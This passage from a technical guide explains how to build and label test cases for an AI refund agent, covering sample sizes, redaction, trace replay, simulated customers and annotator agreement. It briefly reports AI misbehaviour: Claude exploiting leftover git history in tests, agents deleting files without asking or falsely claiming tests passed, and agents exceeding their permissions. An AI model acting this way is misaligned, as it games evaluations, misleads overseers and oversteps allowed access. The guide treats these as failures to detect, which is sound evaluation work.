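The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be near 1%. Kaur, who credits the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives 299 as the exact number needed to rule out 1%. A 1% failure rate would mean four wrongful refunds among the shop's 400 late refund requests each week. If the agent handled all 100 fraud cases correctly, its failure rate on fraud cases could, by the same rule, still be as high as 3%, or six sessions a week.

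The trials have to be independent. Running 30 cases ten times each produces 300 trials but only 30 situations, so a clean result is weak evidence about any others. The graders also have to notice failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, makes the same point about side effects in drug trials. If a grader misses half of all wrongful refunds, the failure rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 apparently clean trials. A small sample also limits how well a grader can be checked. Graders in the study by Rohlfs and colleagues caught all 12 severe failures of one type, but the 95% interval for their true catch rate went down to 73.5%.

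Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. For mistakes that must be this rare, the shop should stop adding cases and put a limit in the software. For example, the refund tool can reject any payment above $200 that lacks a manager's approval. Kaur likewise argues that we have to rely on evidence other than benchmarks for sufficiently rare harms.

### Covering actions with serious consequences

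A rare action can need more cases than a common one. The team should list every tool that lets the agent change or reveal something, and estimate how much harm the worst wrong call could do. Users rarely ask to change an account's email address, but a mistake could give a thief control of the account. Besides the usual pair of cases, each such action needs one where information is missing and one where the tool returns an error.

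The number of combinations can grow quickly, but the set doesn't need a case for every customer. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a technical-support agent at Dell whose golden set has 30 items. The paper argues that a set can realistically cover questions and procedures, but not every support case or account they apply to. For the shop, this means testing an address change before and after dispatch, with a few different orders.

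Their plan for reviewing live traffic samples 400 traces, drawing more heavily from those where the agent's planner failed or the golden set had no clear match, and reserves at least 150 places for questions about particular records. The shop could set similar quotas for its riskiest actions. Since Seshadri and colleagues found large differences between dialects, it should also check that the cases include the varieties of English its customers write.

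### Near-duplicates

Ten wordings of the same request add much less information than ten different requests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

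A standard formula from survey statistics gives the approximate loss. If the set contains V versions of each request, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (V − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For Qiu's templates, ρ was about 0.74. If the shop's 120 refund cases were 12 requests in ten wordings each, with the same ρ, the factor would be 7.7. The 120 cases would then be worth about 16 unrelated ones. Coding tasks from the same software project were far less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04, so the shop should estimate the value from its own results. If it decides to keep related cases, it can use the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which account for the similarity.

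*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) looks for redundant cases in two ways, by similar wording and by similar results across models. Both methods can wrongly flag cases as redundant here. The refund requests on day 30 and day 31 share nearly all their words but require opposite actions. In a regression suite, almost every version of the agent passes almost every case, so matching results don't show that two cases are duplicates. A person should compare the starting situations and criteria before deleting any case.

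Deleting duplicates can also distort the weighted score. Suppose users ask the same question in 30 of the 120 randomly drawn refund sessions. Removing 29 of those sessions would make a common request look rare. The team can instead keep one, run it several times, and count its average result 30 times when calculating the slice's pass rate.

### Consent and personal data

Real sessions contain names, addresses and sometimes health or financial details, so the shop needs a basis for using them before it chooses cases. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out temporary chats and business accounts, and automatically removed identifying information before any analysis, so their results best describe this filtered traffic. The shop's sample would also be unrepresentative if people attempting fraud were less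 likely to consent. It should compare consenting customers with all customers on basic figures, such as the share of refund requests.

Removing personal data carelessly can ruin a case. Suppose the agent opened another customer's order. If "REDACTED" replaces both customer numbers, nobody can tell that they were different. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested this problem with invented customers and 210 faulty runs of automated workflows. A program had to read each trace and repair the fault. It got the correct output in all 210 runs with the full traces, but in only 140 after conventional redaction.

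The redaction didn't protect privacy well either. Encoded email addresses and other traces of identity survived, and a matching program could still identify the customer in more than 220 of 240 runs. Replacing each identity with one pseudonym throughout a run worked much better. The repair program again succeeded in all 210 runs, and the matching program identified nobody. The privacy result is somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues designed the replacement for the same identity formats that appeared in the test.

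Pseudonyms also work well in the text of a customer's message. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which describes a privacy tool for chatbots, argues that realistic substitutes preserve a message's coherence, while redaction destroys it. *Say Something Else* (2026) found across 792 scenarios that pseudonyms balanced privacy and usefulness better than deleting details or making them vaguer. The advantage was smaller in institutional settings, where the sensitive detail is often part of the request.

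In a refund request, for example, the purchase date may help identify the customer but also determines the answer. For the boots, the team can move every date by the same number of days to keep the 48 days between delivery and request. It should keep amounts on the same side of the $200 limit and then check that the expected behaviour hasn't changed.

Unusual facts can identify someone even without a name. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could single out the right customer in 97 of 240 runs, whichever method of removal the researchers used. In one version of the traces, removing selected counts stopped the attack without reducing the number of repairs. If a customer has placed 212 orders and no criterion depends on that number, the shop should change it.

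## Turning recorded sessions into tests that can be rerun

A real session chosen for the shop's golden set is a trace of which tools one version of the agent called and what they returned. Suppose the approved agent looked up the boots by order number and then refunded them on day 48. A new version might list all the customer's orders first, or read the refund policy. The trace has no results for these calls because the old version never made them. It may also lack the customer's answer if the new version asks whether she has worn the boots. To rerun the session, the team needs something that can respond to calls and questions that aren't in the trace.

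### What can stand in for the tools

| Method | What answers the agent's calls | Cost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | Results saved in the trace | Very low | Exact for identical calls, nothing for new ones |
| Mocks | Fixed replies that a developer writes | Low at first, but grows with every new situation | Depends on what the developer foresaw |
| Restored sandbox | The real tool software, running on a private copy of the data | High to build, low to run | High if the copy is complete |
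| Simulated tools | A language model, or code that imitates the tool | Moderate | Plausible replies, some of them wrong |
| Read-only live system | The real tools, with changes blocked | Low | Exact for lookups, but the data keep changing |

These ratings are rough and depend on how complicated the tools are. Recorded responses work well for short sessions with few tools. In longer sessions, the new version will eventually make a call that isn't in the recording. The test should then mark the trial as unfinished, since failing it would penalize the agent for taking a different route. But the team can't simply ignore unfinished trials, because that would leave only the trials where the new version behaved like the old one and make the two versions look more alike than they are.

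Mocks can replace the language model as well as the tools. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services did this for an agent that helps drivers. Fixed replies took the conversation through a greeting and a check of the car. The real model took over when the driver asked for winter tyres, and code checked that it booked the right appointment. This lets a test reach a particular point in a conversation without running the model for the earlier turns. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that mocks every component reveals little about how the real ones work together. They report that testing was faster and faults were easier to diagnose, but they did not measure the savings.

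Simulated tools can replace real software that is hard to copy, but their accuracy can depend on what they are based on. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated and real versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, on 50 real interaction traces. A simulation based only on the documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. Simulations that also drew on how the real tools behaved scored about three times as high on two measures of textual similarity. Specific error messages matter because an agent may react quite differently to "request failed" and "refund already issued".

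In *Gecko* (2026), a language model simulated the tool results and an LLM judge assessed whether the agent had completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it caught 87.5% of failures either way. Simulation therefore led to more false alarms on that benchmark but no more missed failures.

A team can check a simulated tool by comparing its outputs with the real results of recorded calls. The grading instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) make a useful checklist: format, facts, completeness, consistency with earlier calls, and the handling of errors and empty results. Consistency is easy to overlook. If the agent issues a refund, for example, the next order lookup has to show it. Delays and interface changes are harder to imitate, and the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists both among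 the things simulated environments often model poorly.

A read-only connection to the live shop avoids these errors, but it cannot test a refund, and the boots order may have changed by next week. The best choice for the shop is probably a sandbox for orders and refunds, with mocks for outside services such as text messages and card payments.

### Testing only the next decision

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to run tools. It cuts a trace just before an agent made a bad decision, gives the earlier part to another model, and grades only that model's next turn. That turn can contain text, tool calls or both, but the calls are never run. Williams and colleagues used a similar method to predict behaviour after release, while *TraceDance* uses it to build tests for any bad behaviour that a developer describes in words.

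The position of the cut depends on the behaviour:

| Bad behaviour | What the test keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful action, such as deleting files without asking | Everything before the action | The action and what followed |
| A poor response to a failure, such as repeating the same call | The failure | The response |
| A false claim, such as saying that tests passed | The work and its results | The claim |

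The part of the session that is kept must end before the old model reveals its decision. If the shop's agent wrote "I'll refund that now" before it called the refund tool, the cut has to come before that message. Min and colleagues also remove the old model's private reasoning, which could mislead the new one.

Having a language model read every session would cost too much, so code first searches for visible signs such as tool errors, particular arguments or a suspicious order of events. A cheap language model then reads only the matches and confirms whether the behaviour occurred. For a successful request, code scanned about 128,000 sessions on average, including repeats, and left 706 candidates for the model to check, which produced about 40 test cases. With the same budget for model use, this method found 57 sessions with the behaviour on average, compared with 37 for a keyword search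 and 17 when the model read sessions directly.

At the shop, code could list every refund that the agent issued more than 30 days after delivery. Suppose it finds 20 in a week. The model might rule out eight because the customer first wrote before the deadline, which leaves the 12 wrongful refunds. But the search would miss sessions where the agent promised a late refund and never called the tool. Min and colleagues found such gaps when they compared their code searches with cases that a model had found by reading sessions. The code found all eight cases of one behaviour, but only 63% and 76% of the cases of two others. So the shop should also read some sessions that the code did not flag.

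Min and colleagues collected 252,557 sessions from Claude Code, a coding agent, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose one. They used these to build 107 benchmarks with 4,125 test cases. Two people independently reviewed each of 100 sampled cases, and in 84 both confirmed that the session showed the requested behaviour. They disagreed about 11 of the other 16. The method is accurate enough to save a lot of searching, but a person should still review each case before it enters a golden set.

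Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of the cases on average. Every case comes from a point where an agent had already gone wrong, so this does not mean that agents misbehave three-quarters of the time. The grading was also strict. Of the failed responses, 57% avoided the bad behaviour but fell short in some other way, while 38% repeated it. The shop should record these two kinds of failure separately, since a clumsy refusal is much less serious than a wrongful refund.

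Grading one turn also misses whatever the agent does next. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same cases. Nearly all of the to-do list responses contained no other tool call, and some of the models might have gone on to do the right thing. Similarly, if the shop's new version writes that it will check the refund policy, one turn can't show whether it will then refuse. A turn that passes may also fail in practice, for example because the refund tool rejects the call. And because the test starts after the old version's first steps, it can't show whether the new version would have reached this situation on its own.

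Min and colleagues gave every model the recorded system prompt and tool descriptions, which makes for a fair comparison between models. The shop more often wants to test a new prompt, so it has to replace the recorded prompt in the old trace with the new one. If the new version also has different tools, the earlier tool calls may no longer make sense and the case needs a full rerun.

### Rebuilding the environment

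A full rerun needs the files or database as they were before the session began. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) recover these for coding agents in *Trace2Eval*. They began with 20,000 traces, of which 14,603 concerned code. A program chose 300 that resembled the coding traces in features such as the type of task and the user's role. Language models then voted on which requests were clear, difficult enough and possible to rebuild, and people settled the borderline cases, leaving 129 tasks.

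To rebuild the files, language model agents first copy out whatever the trace reveals about them. They undo the old agent's edits and leave out any files it created, because those might reveal the solution. They download missing public data and write plausible contents for missing private files, with a note that these are guesses. The order of events helps them work out which software was installed at the start. If the old agent used a package before installing it, the package must already have been there, but a package it installed partway through should be left out of the starting environment.

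Shi and colleagues then replay the recorded tool calls in the rebuilt environment. A language model compares each result with the recorded one and scores it from 0 to 1. The replay score is the average of these scores. Low scores point to missing files or software, so the agents repair the environment and try again, typically making up to three attempts in total.

In trials of the method on other cases, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces (82.6%), the sets of files that the agent starts with. The mean replay score for 132 rebuilt environments was 0.9175. Repairs guided by replay helped most where large differences remained, but in a small comparison they lowered the average for the easiest cases from 0.99 to 0.93. A team should therefore keep the best-scoring version, which may not be the last. Some finished tasks lacked essential files even after people had checked them.

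A high replay score can also mislead. If 11 of 12 calls match perfectly and the twelfth returns no delivery date, the score is 0.92 but a refund test is useless. Even a perfect score shows only that the environment works for the calls the old agent made. The shop should also try a few routes that the old agent didn't take, such as listing all the customer's orders.

The selection rules excluded requests that depended on private inputs, remote systems or internal platforms that nobody could reproduce. They would exclude nearly every session at the shop. But the shop owns its order database, so it can copy the relevant records, which is far easier than inferring them from a trace. It should save those records at the start of each session it might want to rerun, because they may change before someone chooses that session as a test case.

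### Simulated customers

Some cases can be rerun without a simulated customer. If a customer asks where her parcel is and gives the order number, the agent can answer in one turn. If the agent needs to ask a predictable question first, the test can supply a fixed reply. Longer conversations need a simulated customer, which is a language model with private instructions about what the customer wants and knows.

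In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how well such models follow their instructions. They tested the same agent on 375 tasks in telecoms, air travel, retail and banking, changing only the simulated customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each simulated customer attempted each task only once, so chance explains some of the range, though probably not most of it.

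The simulated customers' most common mistake was revealing information too early. For example, one phone customer gave his name and number before the agent had asked for either. Revealing information early barely changed the agent's success rate, but in successful sessions the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. In 24.4% of successful sessions, the customer broke its instructions in some way. At the shop, if a customer volunteers her order number, the session can't test whether the agent asks which boots she means.

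A simulated customer can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real one. Zhou and colleagues found that agents succeed more often with most general-purpose simulated customers than with people. They also scored how closely each model resembled people overall. The best model scored 76 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 93. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour did no better, scoring 47 to 67. The people were paid volunteers playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulated ones.

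Simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri and colleagues chose some retail tasks that their agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at these tasks. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Five runs give only a rough estimate, so luck may account for part of both gaps. Still, the gaps run in opposite directions, so the shop cannot correct for simulated customers by subtracting a fixed number of points from every score.

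The shop can reduce these problems by giving the simulated customer the first message from the trace and a list of facts she should reveal only if asked. Code can flag trials where she reveals one too soon. The old and new versions of the agent should face the same simulated customer, because otherwise a change in the customer could look like a regression in the agent. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold.

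### A clean start for every trial

Every trial of a case should begin from the same state. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several trials fail together, so their results are no longer independent. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the git history, a log of code changes, from previous trials.

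The shop's database can cause the same problem. If the agent correctly refunds an order on day 30 and nobody resets the database, the next trial begins with a refund already in place, so an agent that did nothing would pass the check that a refund exists. The shop should create a new copy of the data for each trial and delete it afterwards. It also has to clear any memory the agent has stored about the customer. The shop can look for leftovers by running the cases in a different order, since a case that passes only after another one has run is probably using something the other left behind.

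The team should also set the same fixed date for the system prompt, the database and every tool. If the test uses the computer's real clock, a refund request on day 30 becomes a request on day 31 when the team reruns it the next day, and the correct answer changes from yes to no. If the prompt gives the date as 20 May but the refund tool uses today's date, the tool may reject a refund that the agent was right to issue.

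### One refund case from trace to test

Suppose the code search finds the session in which the approved agent refunded the boots. The team replaces the customer's personal details with pseudonyms and turns the trace into a test:

| What the trace contains | What the test uses |
|---|---|
| The customer says the boots don't fit and asks for her money back | The same opening message |
| The order lookup shows boots for $140, delivered on 2 April | The same order in a new copy of the database |
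| She receives a one-time code by text message and types it in | A mock that gives the simulated customer a code, which she reveals only if asked |
| The refund tool pays $140 | A working refund tool, with no refund in the database at the start |
| The session takes place on 20 May | A clock fixed at 20 May |

The trace does not show whether she has other orders, because the old agent never looked. This affects the expected behaviour, because the agent should ask which boots she means if she recently ordered two pairs. The team checks a database backup from that day and finds only one order. Without a backup, the team would have to assume there was only one and note the assumption in the case record.

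The team then replays the old agent's calls. The order lookup should return the same details, and the refund tool should pay $140. The second check matters because a broken refund tool would leave no refund behind even if an agent tried to pay one. The graders should fail this replay because it ends with a late refund. After a reset, they should pass the reference solution, in which the agent refuses and explains the 30-day limit. They should also pass a trial in which the agent offers an exchange and the customer accepts.

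The team can keep a shorter version of the same test for quick checks. They cut the trace just after the order lookup, before the old agent asked for the code, because that request may already imply a refund. The new agent fails if it promises or issues a refund in its next turn, and passes if it refuses and gives the correct reason. If it does anything else, such as reading the policy, the team runs the full test.

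## Labelling cases when annotators disagree

The boots case was easy to label because the policy allows only one answer on day 48. Other sessions are harder. Suppose two of the shop's support staff, acting as annotators, each read the same 200 recorded sessions and decide whether the agent behaved acceptably. They both pass 170 sessions and both fail 10, but disagree on the other 20. Settling those 20 labels by coin toss would not show the team why the annotators disagreed, and the right response depends on the reason.

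### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator reads the delivery date as 20 April instead of 2 April and passes a late refund | Correct the label and leave the guidelines alone |
| Missing context | The customer mentions a promise from a phone call, and only one annotator has looked up the call | Add the missing facts and have both annotators label the session again |
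| Ambiguous policy | The customer wore the boots indoors for an evening, and the policy covers only "unused" items | Ask the product owner for a ruling, then relabel every affected case |
| A real difference of judgement | The agent correctly refuses a bereaved customer, and one annotator finds the reply cold | Keep both judgements and don't turn either into a hard rule |

If the team treats annotators' slips as gaps in the policy, the guidelines fill up with rules nobody needs. Dismissing a gap in the policy as a slip means the same dispute will come back in the next similar case.

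The team can find the cause of a disagreement by ruling out the simpler causes first. It asks both annotators to reread the session, which catches most slips, and then gives them the same facts. When nobody can recover a missing fact, the team can drop the session or turn it into a case where the agent should ask for that fact. If the annotators still disagree with the same facts, each names the policy clause that decides the case. Different readings of the same clause suggest that the policy is ambiguous. If they agree on the facts and on what the policy requires, they differ in judgement.

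Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, similarly distinguish missing context from criteria that are too vague. Either can leave an item with more than one reasonable rating, which they call rating indeterminacy. A single annotator can notice this too, so disagreement between annotators is only one sign of it.

### From two labels to a decision

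The annotators should work separately, since someone who has seen a colleague's answer may be influenced by it. They mark each session pass or fail, write a sentence naming the clause they relied on, and note any fact they were missing. The team calculates agreement before anyone discusses the sessions, because discussion would inflate it.

A third person, the adjudicator, then reads the 20 disputed sessions together with both sets of reasons. Suppose she finds that seven disagreements are slips, three come from missing context, eight from an ambiguous policy and two from differences of judgement. She can correct the slips herself and send the eight policy questions to the product owner.

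Comparing annotators' reasons is also worthwhile for some of the 180 sessions where the labels match, because annotators can agree on a label even when the policy is ambiguous. For example, two annotators might both pass a refund on the worn boots, one because she thinks an evening indoors doesn't count as use and the other because he overlooked the customer's remark about wearing them.

Suppose the product owner rules that trying shoes on indoors is fine if the soles are unmarked. The team adds the ruling to the guidelines, with the disputed session as an example, and searches the golden set for other cases about worn items. More rulings will follow, because grading outputs tends to change the criteria people need.

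Finally, both annotators label fresh sessions under the revised guidelines, because relabelling the old ones would partly test whether they remember the rulings. Even with fresh sessions, the change in agreement is only a rough measure of improvement. If agreement rose from 90% on the first 200 sessions to 94% on another 200, the gain of four points would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. The team will learn more by adding sessions about worn items and checking whether the annotators still disagree about them.

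### Cohen's kappa

The two annotators agreed on 180 of 200 sessions, or 90%. That sounds high, but two people who passed almost everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the annotators used each label as often as they did but chose sessions at random. The 20 splits went ten each way, so each annotator passed 180 sessions (90%) and failed 20 (10%). By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sessions and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes p_e 0.82:

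κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The annotators' agreement exceeded chance by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. With 200 sessions, the standard error is about 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

Kappa doesn't show whether one annotator is stricter than the other. If one annotator had failed all 20 disputed sessions and the other had passed them, kappa would be 0.46, almost the same as before, even though that pattern would suggest the two were applying different standards. The team should therefore also look at the four counts used to calculate kappa.

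### Why rare labels lower kappa

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators each make independent mistakes on 5% of sessions. If half the sessions are true failures, their kappa will be about 0.81. If only 5% are, it will be about 0.45, even though the annotators' error rate is the same. A golden set with many extra fraud cases can therefore produce a higher kappa than ordinary traffic, so kappas are comparable only between sets with a similar mix of labels.

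Two other statistics often appear beside it. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement you would expect if all the labels were shuffled at random among the sessions. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped sessions. It can also count a split between 4 and 5 on a five-point scale as less serious than one between 1 and 5. But for pass-or-fail labels from two people, alpha is usually close to kappa, and it is just as sensitive to rare labels.

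Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels it uses

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of sessions that the annotators pass. The idea is that annotators guess only on hard sessions, and that there are few of those when nearly everything gets the same label. At a pass share of 90%, AC1 puts chance agreement at 0.18 where kappa puts it at 0.82.

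The statistics can differ widely even when raw agreement stays at 90%:

| Both pass | Both fail | Split (half each way) | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 170 | 10 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 180 | 0 | 20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, the annotators never agreed on a failure, but AC1 is higher than in the other rows. AC1 describes how often their labels match overall, so a higher value does not show that they can recognise failures, which is what the shop needs them to do.

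Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give a real and even more extreme example in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, a study of agents that exceed their permissions because the extra access seems useful. Three LLM judges reviewed 600 transcripts in which an agent had done this and decided whether the first unauthorised action helped with the task. Their raw agreement was 92.4% and AC1 was 0.921, but Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa for three or more raters, was only 0.045.

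The gap arose because the judges' combined verdict was that 97.4% of these actions helped with the task. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 92% under Fleiss' kappa and about 4% under AC1. Both statistics are correct, but they measure different things. AC1 reflects that the judges nearly always gave the same verdict, while kappa reflects that their agreement about which actions were the exceptions was barely better than chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* calls the exercise exploratory, and because all three judges were language models, it doesn't show how well people would agree.

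A simpler figure is more useful to the shop than any of the three. Of the 20 sessions that one annotator failed, the other failed only ten. Agreement on failures is 50%, which is poor if the shop will use those labels to decide whether a new version can go live.

Careful procedure doesn't guarantee a high kappa. Shi and colleagues had two people with software experience grade 56 pieces of work by coding agents, scoring each on 11 qualities from 0 to 2 and giving written reasons. The researchers used the differences to revise the guidelines, and a third person set the final grades after reading both sets of scores and reasons. Kappa between the first two graders still averaged 0.34. It was 0.62 for whether the code ran and 0.00 for readability.

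Uneven grades may explain part of this. Graders' agreement with the final grades on whether work was usable at all averaged 92.9%. But it also makes sense that people agree more about whether a program runs than about whether its code is easy to read. At the shop, annotators will probably agree more about whether a refund exists than about whether a refusal was friendly.

### Whether every case has one correct label

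Adjudicating a disputed case means assuming that it has, or can be given, one correct label. This assumption is hard to avoid for many of an agent's decisions. If 60% of annotators would refund the boots and 40% would refuse, the agent can't satisfy everyone by refunding 60% of the price. The shop also needs a clear verdict on each case to decide whether a new version of the agent breaks its policy.

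Adjudication can still replace two opinions with a third. In Shi and colleagues' study, the first two graders scored the number of useful extra features an average of 0.70 points lower than the adjudicator did, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The adjudicator may have noticed features that both graders had missed, or may have had a more generous idea of what counted. The final label alone doesn't show which happened, so the case record should keep the original labels and reasons.

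Researchers who study human label variation argue that teams should often keep the whole distribution of judgements. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), which tests models on tasks such as detecting hate speech, warns that combining labels can favour the majority's view and hide real uncertainty. It scores models separately on items where annotators agreed and items where they didn't. The shop could score tone the same way, separating replies annotators agreed on from those they didn't, so that a change on contested replies isn't mistaken for a change on clear ones.

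A single label can differ from the one most annotators would choose. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new judgements for each item in a sample from a task where annotators decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The new majority matched the original label for 83% of the items first labelled as contradictions, 71% of those labelled neutral and 69% of those labelled as supported. The new majority isn't necessarily right, but a test that relied on the original labels would have marked many of its answers wrong.

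Some disagreement is also too regular to be carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the effects of item difficulty, annotators' personal tendencies, and the way particular annotators respond to particular items. In its case study, where people judged whether one sentence follows from another, stable personal tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement between annotators explained the labels better than item difficulty alone. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also found that annotators differed in how often they used each label. But both studies used the same dataset, VariErr, so they don't independently confirm each other.

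Regular disagreement may still come from a mistake, since an annotator who misunderstands a rule will misapply it consistently. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) sensibly avoids assuming that label variation is all signal or all noise. Written reasons can show whether an annotator has misread the rule or values something different.

### What a forced choice hides

Guerdan and colleagues object to an earlier step, the instruction to pick just one label. Suppose 100 people judge whether a refusal is friendly enough, and 65 say yes. This result could come from 65 people who think only "yes" is reasonable and 35 who think only "no" is. It could also come from 50 who think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 who think only "no" is, and 30 who could accept either and split evenly. "Yes" is reasonable to 65 people in the first case and 80 in the second, but the forced choice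 gives 65 to 35 in both.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from forced choices which ratings annotators find reasonable, unless the instructions cover every case where more than one rating is reasonable. One solution is to let annotators select every rating they find reasonable. For yes-or-no questions, another is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

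The difference can affect which LLM judge a team chooses. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that picking a judge by its agreement with forced choices could produce one up to 31% worse than picking it by its agreement with the sets of ratings people found reasonable. In an early version of their toxicity test, the judge that ranked first on the reasonable sets ranked second from last on forced choices. Both findings use the reasonable sets as the standard. That works well for toxicity or tone, but less well for refunds, where an annotator may consider an answer reasonable even though the shop's policy forbids it.

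Most of this evidence comes from tasks where nobody has the authority to settle the answer. The shop does have such authority over its refunds, so it needs to match the method to the decision:

| Decision | Example | What the case should record |
|---|---|---|
| The policy requires one action | Refuse a refund on day 48 | One adjudicated label |
| The policy allows several actions | Refuse, with or without offering an exchange | Every acceptable action |
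| People judge quality differently | Whether a refusal is warm enough | The share of annotators who accept it |
| Experts must act on thin evidence | Whether to send an odd order to the fraud team | The experts' split and a threshold for acting |

The person who owns the fraud policy might decide that the agent should refer the odd order if at least three of ten analysts would investigate it. A majority vote would let the order through if only four would investigate, even though a missed fraud may cost far more than a short delay. The threshold turns the analysts' votes into one required action, and the team can change the threshold later without collecting new labels.

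The distribution of annotators' labels is useful even when a case needs a single label. If four of ten trained annotators think wearing boots indoors counts as use, many customers probably do too. The product owner decides the label, but the disagreement is a reason to rewrite the returns page.

### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, whereas the Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, gives more weight to those who seem more reliable. It assumes that each session has a true label that nobody observes, and that annotators make mistakes independently. It estimates how common each true label is, and how often each annotator gives each possible answer when the true label is pass and when it is fail.

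The calculation goes round in a loop. It starts with the majority votes as provisional labels and works out each annotator's error rates from them. It then uses these rates to calculate the probability of each true label for every session, and uses the probabilities to estimate the error rates again. It stops when the numbers settle. For one session, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

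P(k) × P(A's answer | k) × P(B's answer | k) × P(C's answer | k)

Suppose 10% of sessions are true failures. Annotator A catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of good sessions. B and C each catch 60% and wrongly fail 10%. On one session A says fail, while B and C say pass:

- Fail: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0144
- Pass: 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.0073

Most annotators labelled this session a pass, but the probability of a true failure is 0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0073), or 66%, so the adjudicator should look at it early.

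Two annotators aren't enough to estimate all this. With pass-or-fail labels, the method has five unknowns (the share of true failures and two error rates for each person), but two people's answers supply only three independent frequencies. Three annotators supply seven frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough, though the estimates will be rough if failures are rare. The shop could instead mix in some sessions with settled answers and measure each annotator's errors on those directly.

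The method's bigger weakness is that it assumes annotators make mistakes independently. If B and C misread "unused" in the same way, the method may rate them as reliable and A as careless. It also treats real differences of judgement as errors. The shop should use the method to find annotators who need help and sessions that need a second look, and leave disputes about policy to the product owner.

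### More cases or more annotators

Labels cost money, so a team has to choose between labelling many cases a few times and a few cases many times. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They took the answer patterns from five sets of human judgements about toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They then simulated one model that answered like the people and another whose answers were distorted, and looked for the smallest number of labels needed to tell the two apart.

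The best split between the number of items and the number of annotators per item depended on the metric. For accuracy against the majority vote, one or two annotators per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The fifth, which had 12 possible labels, did best with 100. For comparisons of the full spread of answers, the best number was between 40 and 240 annotators per item. These comparisons didn't need more labels overall, since the smallest sufficient total was 250 to 1,000, compared with 250 to 2,500 for accuracy.

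In a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty say that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. This advice fits questions of tone much better than majority-vote accuracy, for which their own simulations mostly favoured one or two annotators. Pandita and colleagues didn't collect new labels to check their results. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a different way of resampling the data cut the number of annotators required per item from 100 to 40 for two measures. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any exact number.

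The shop still has reason to double-label its cases, even though one annotator per item has worked for comparing two models over thousands of items. Occasional wrong labels largely average out in such a comparison. But a golden set also uses its cases one at a time, so a single wrong label can make every correct version of the agent fail that case.

The simulations also counted only the cost of labels. An agent case needs a database, a fixed clock and perhaps a simulated customer, so adding a case costs much more than adding an opinion. If the shop wants to estimate an average score, such as how friendly replies are, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of annotators per case:

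K = √[(cost of building a case/cost of one label) × (variance between annotators/variance between cases)]

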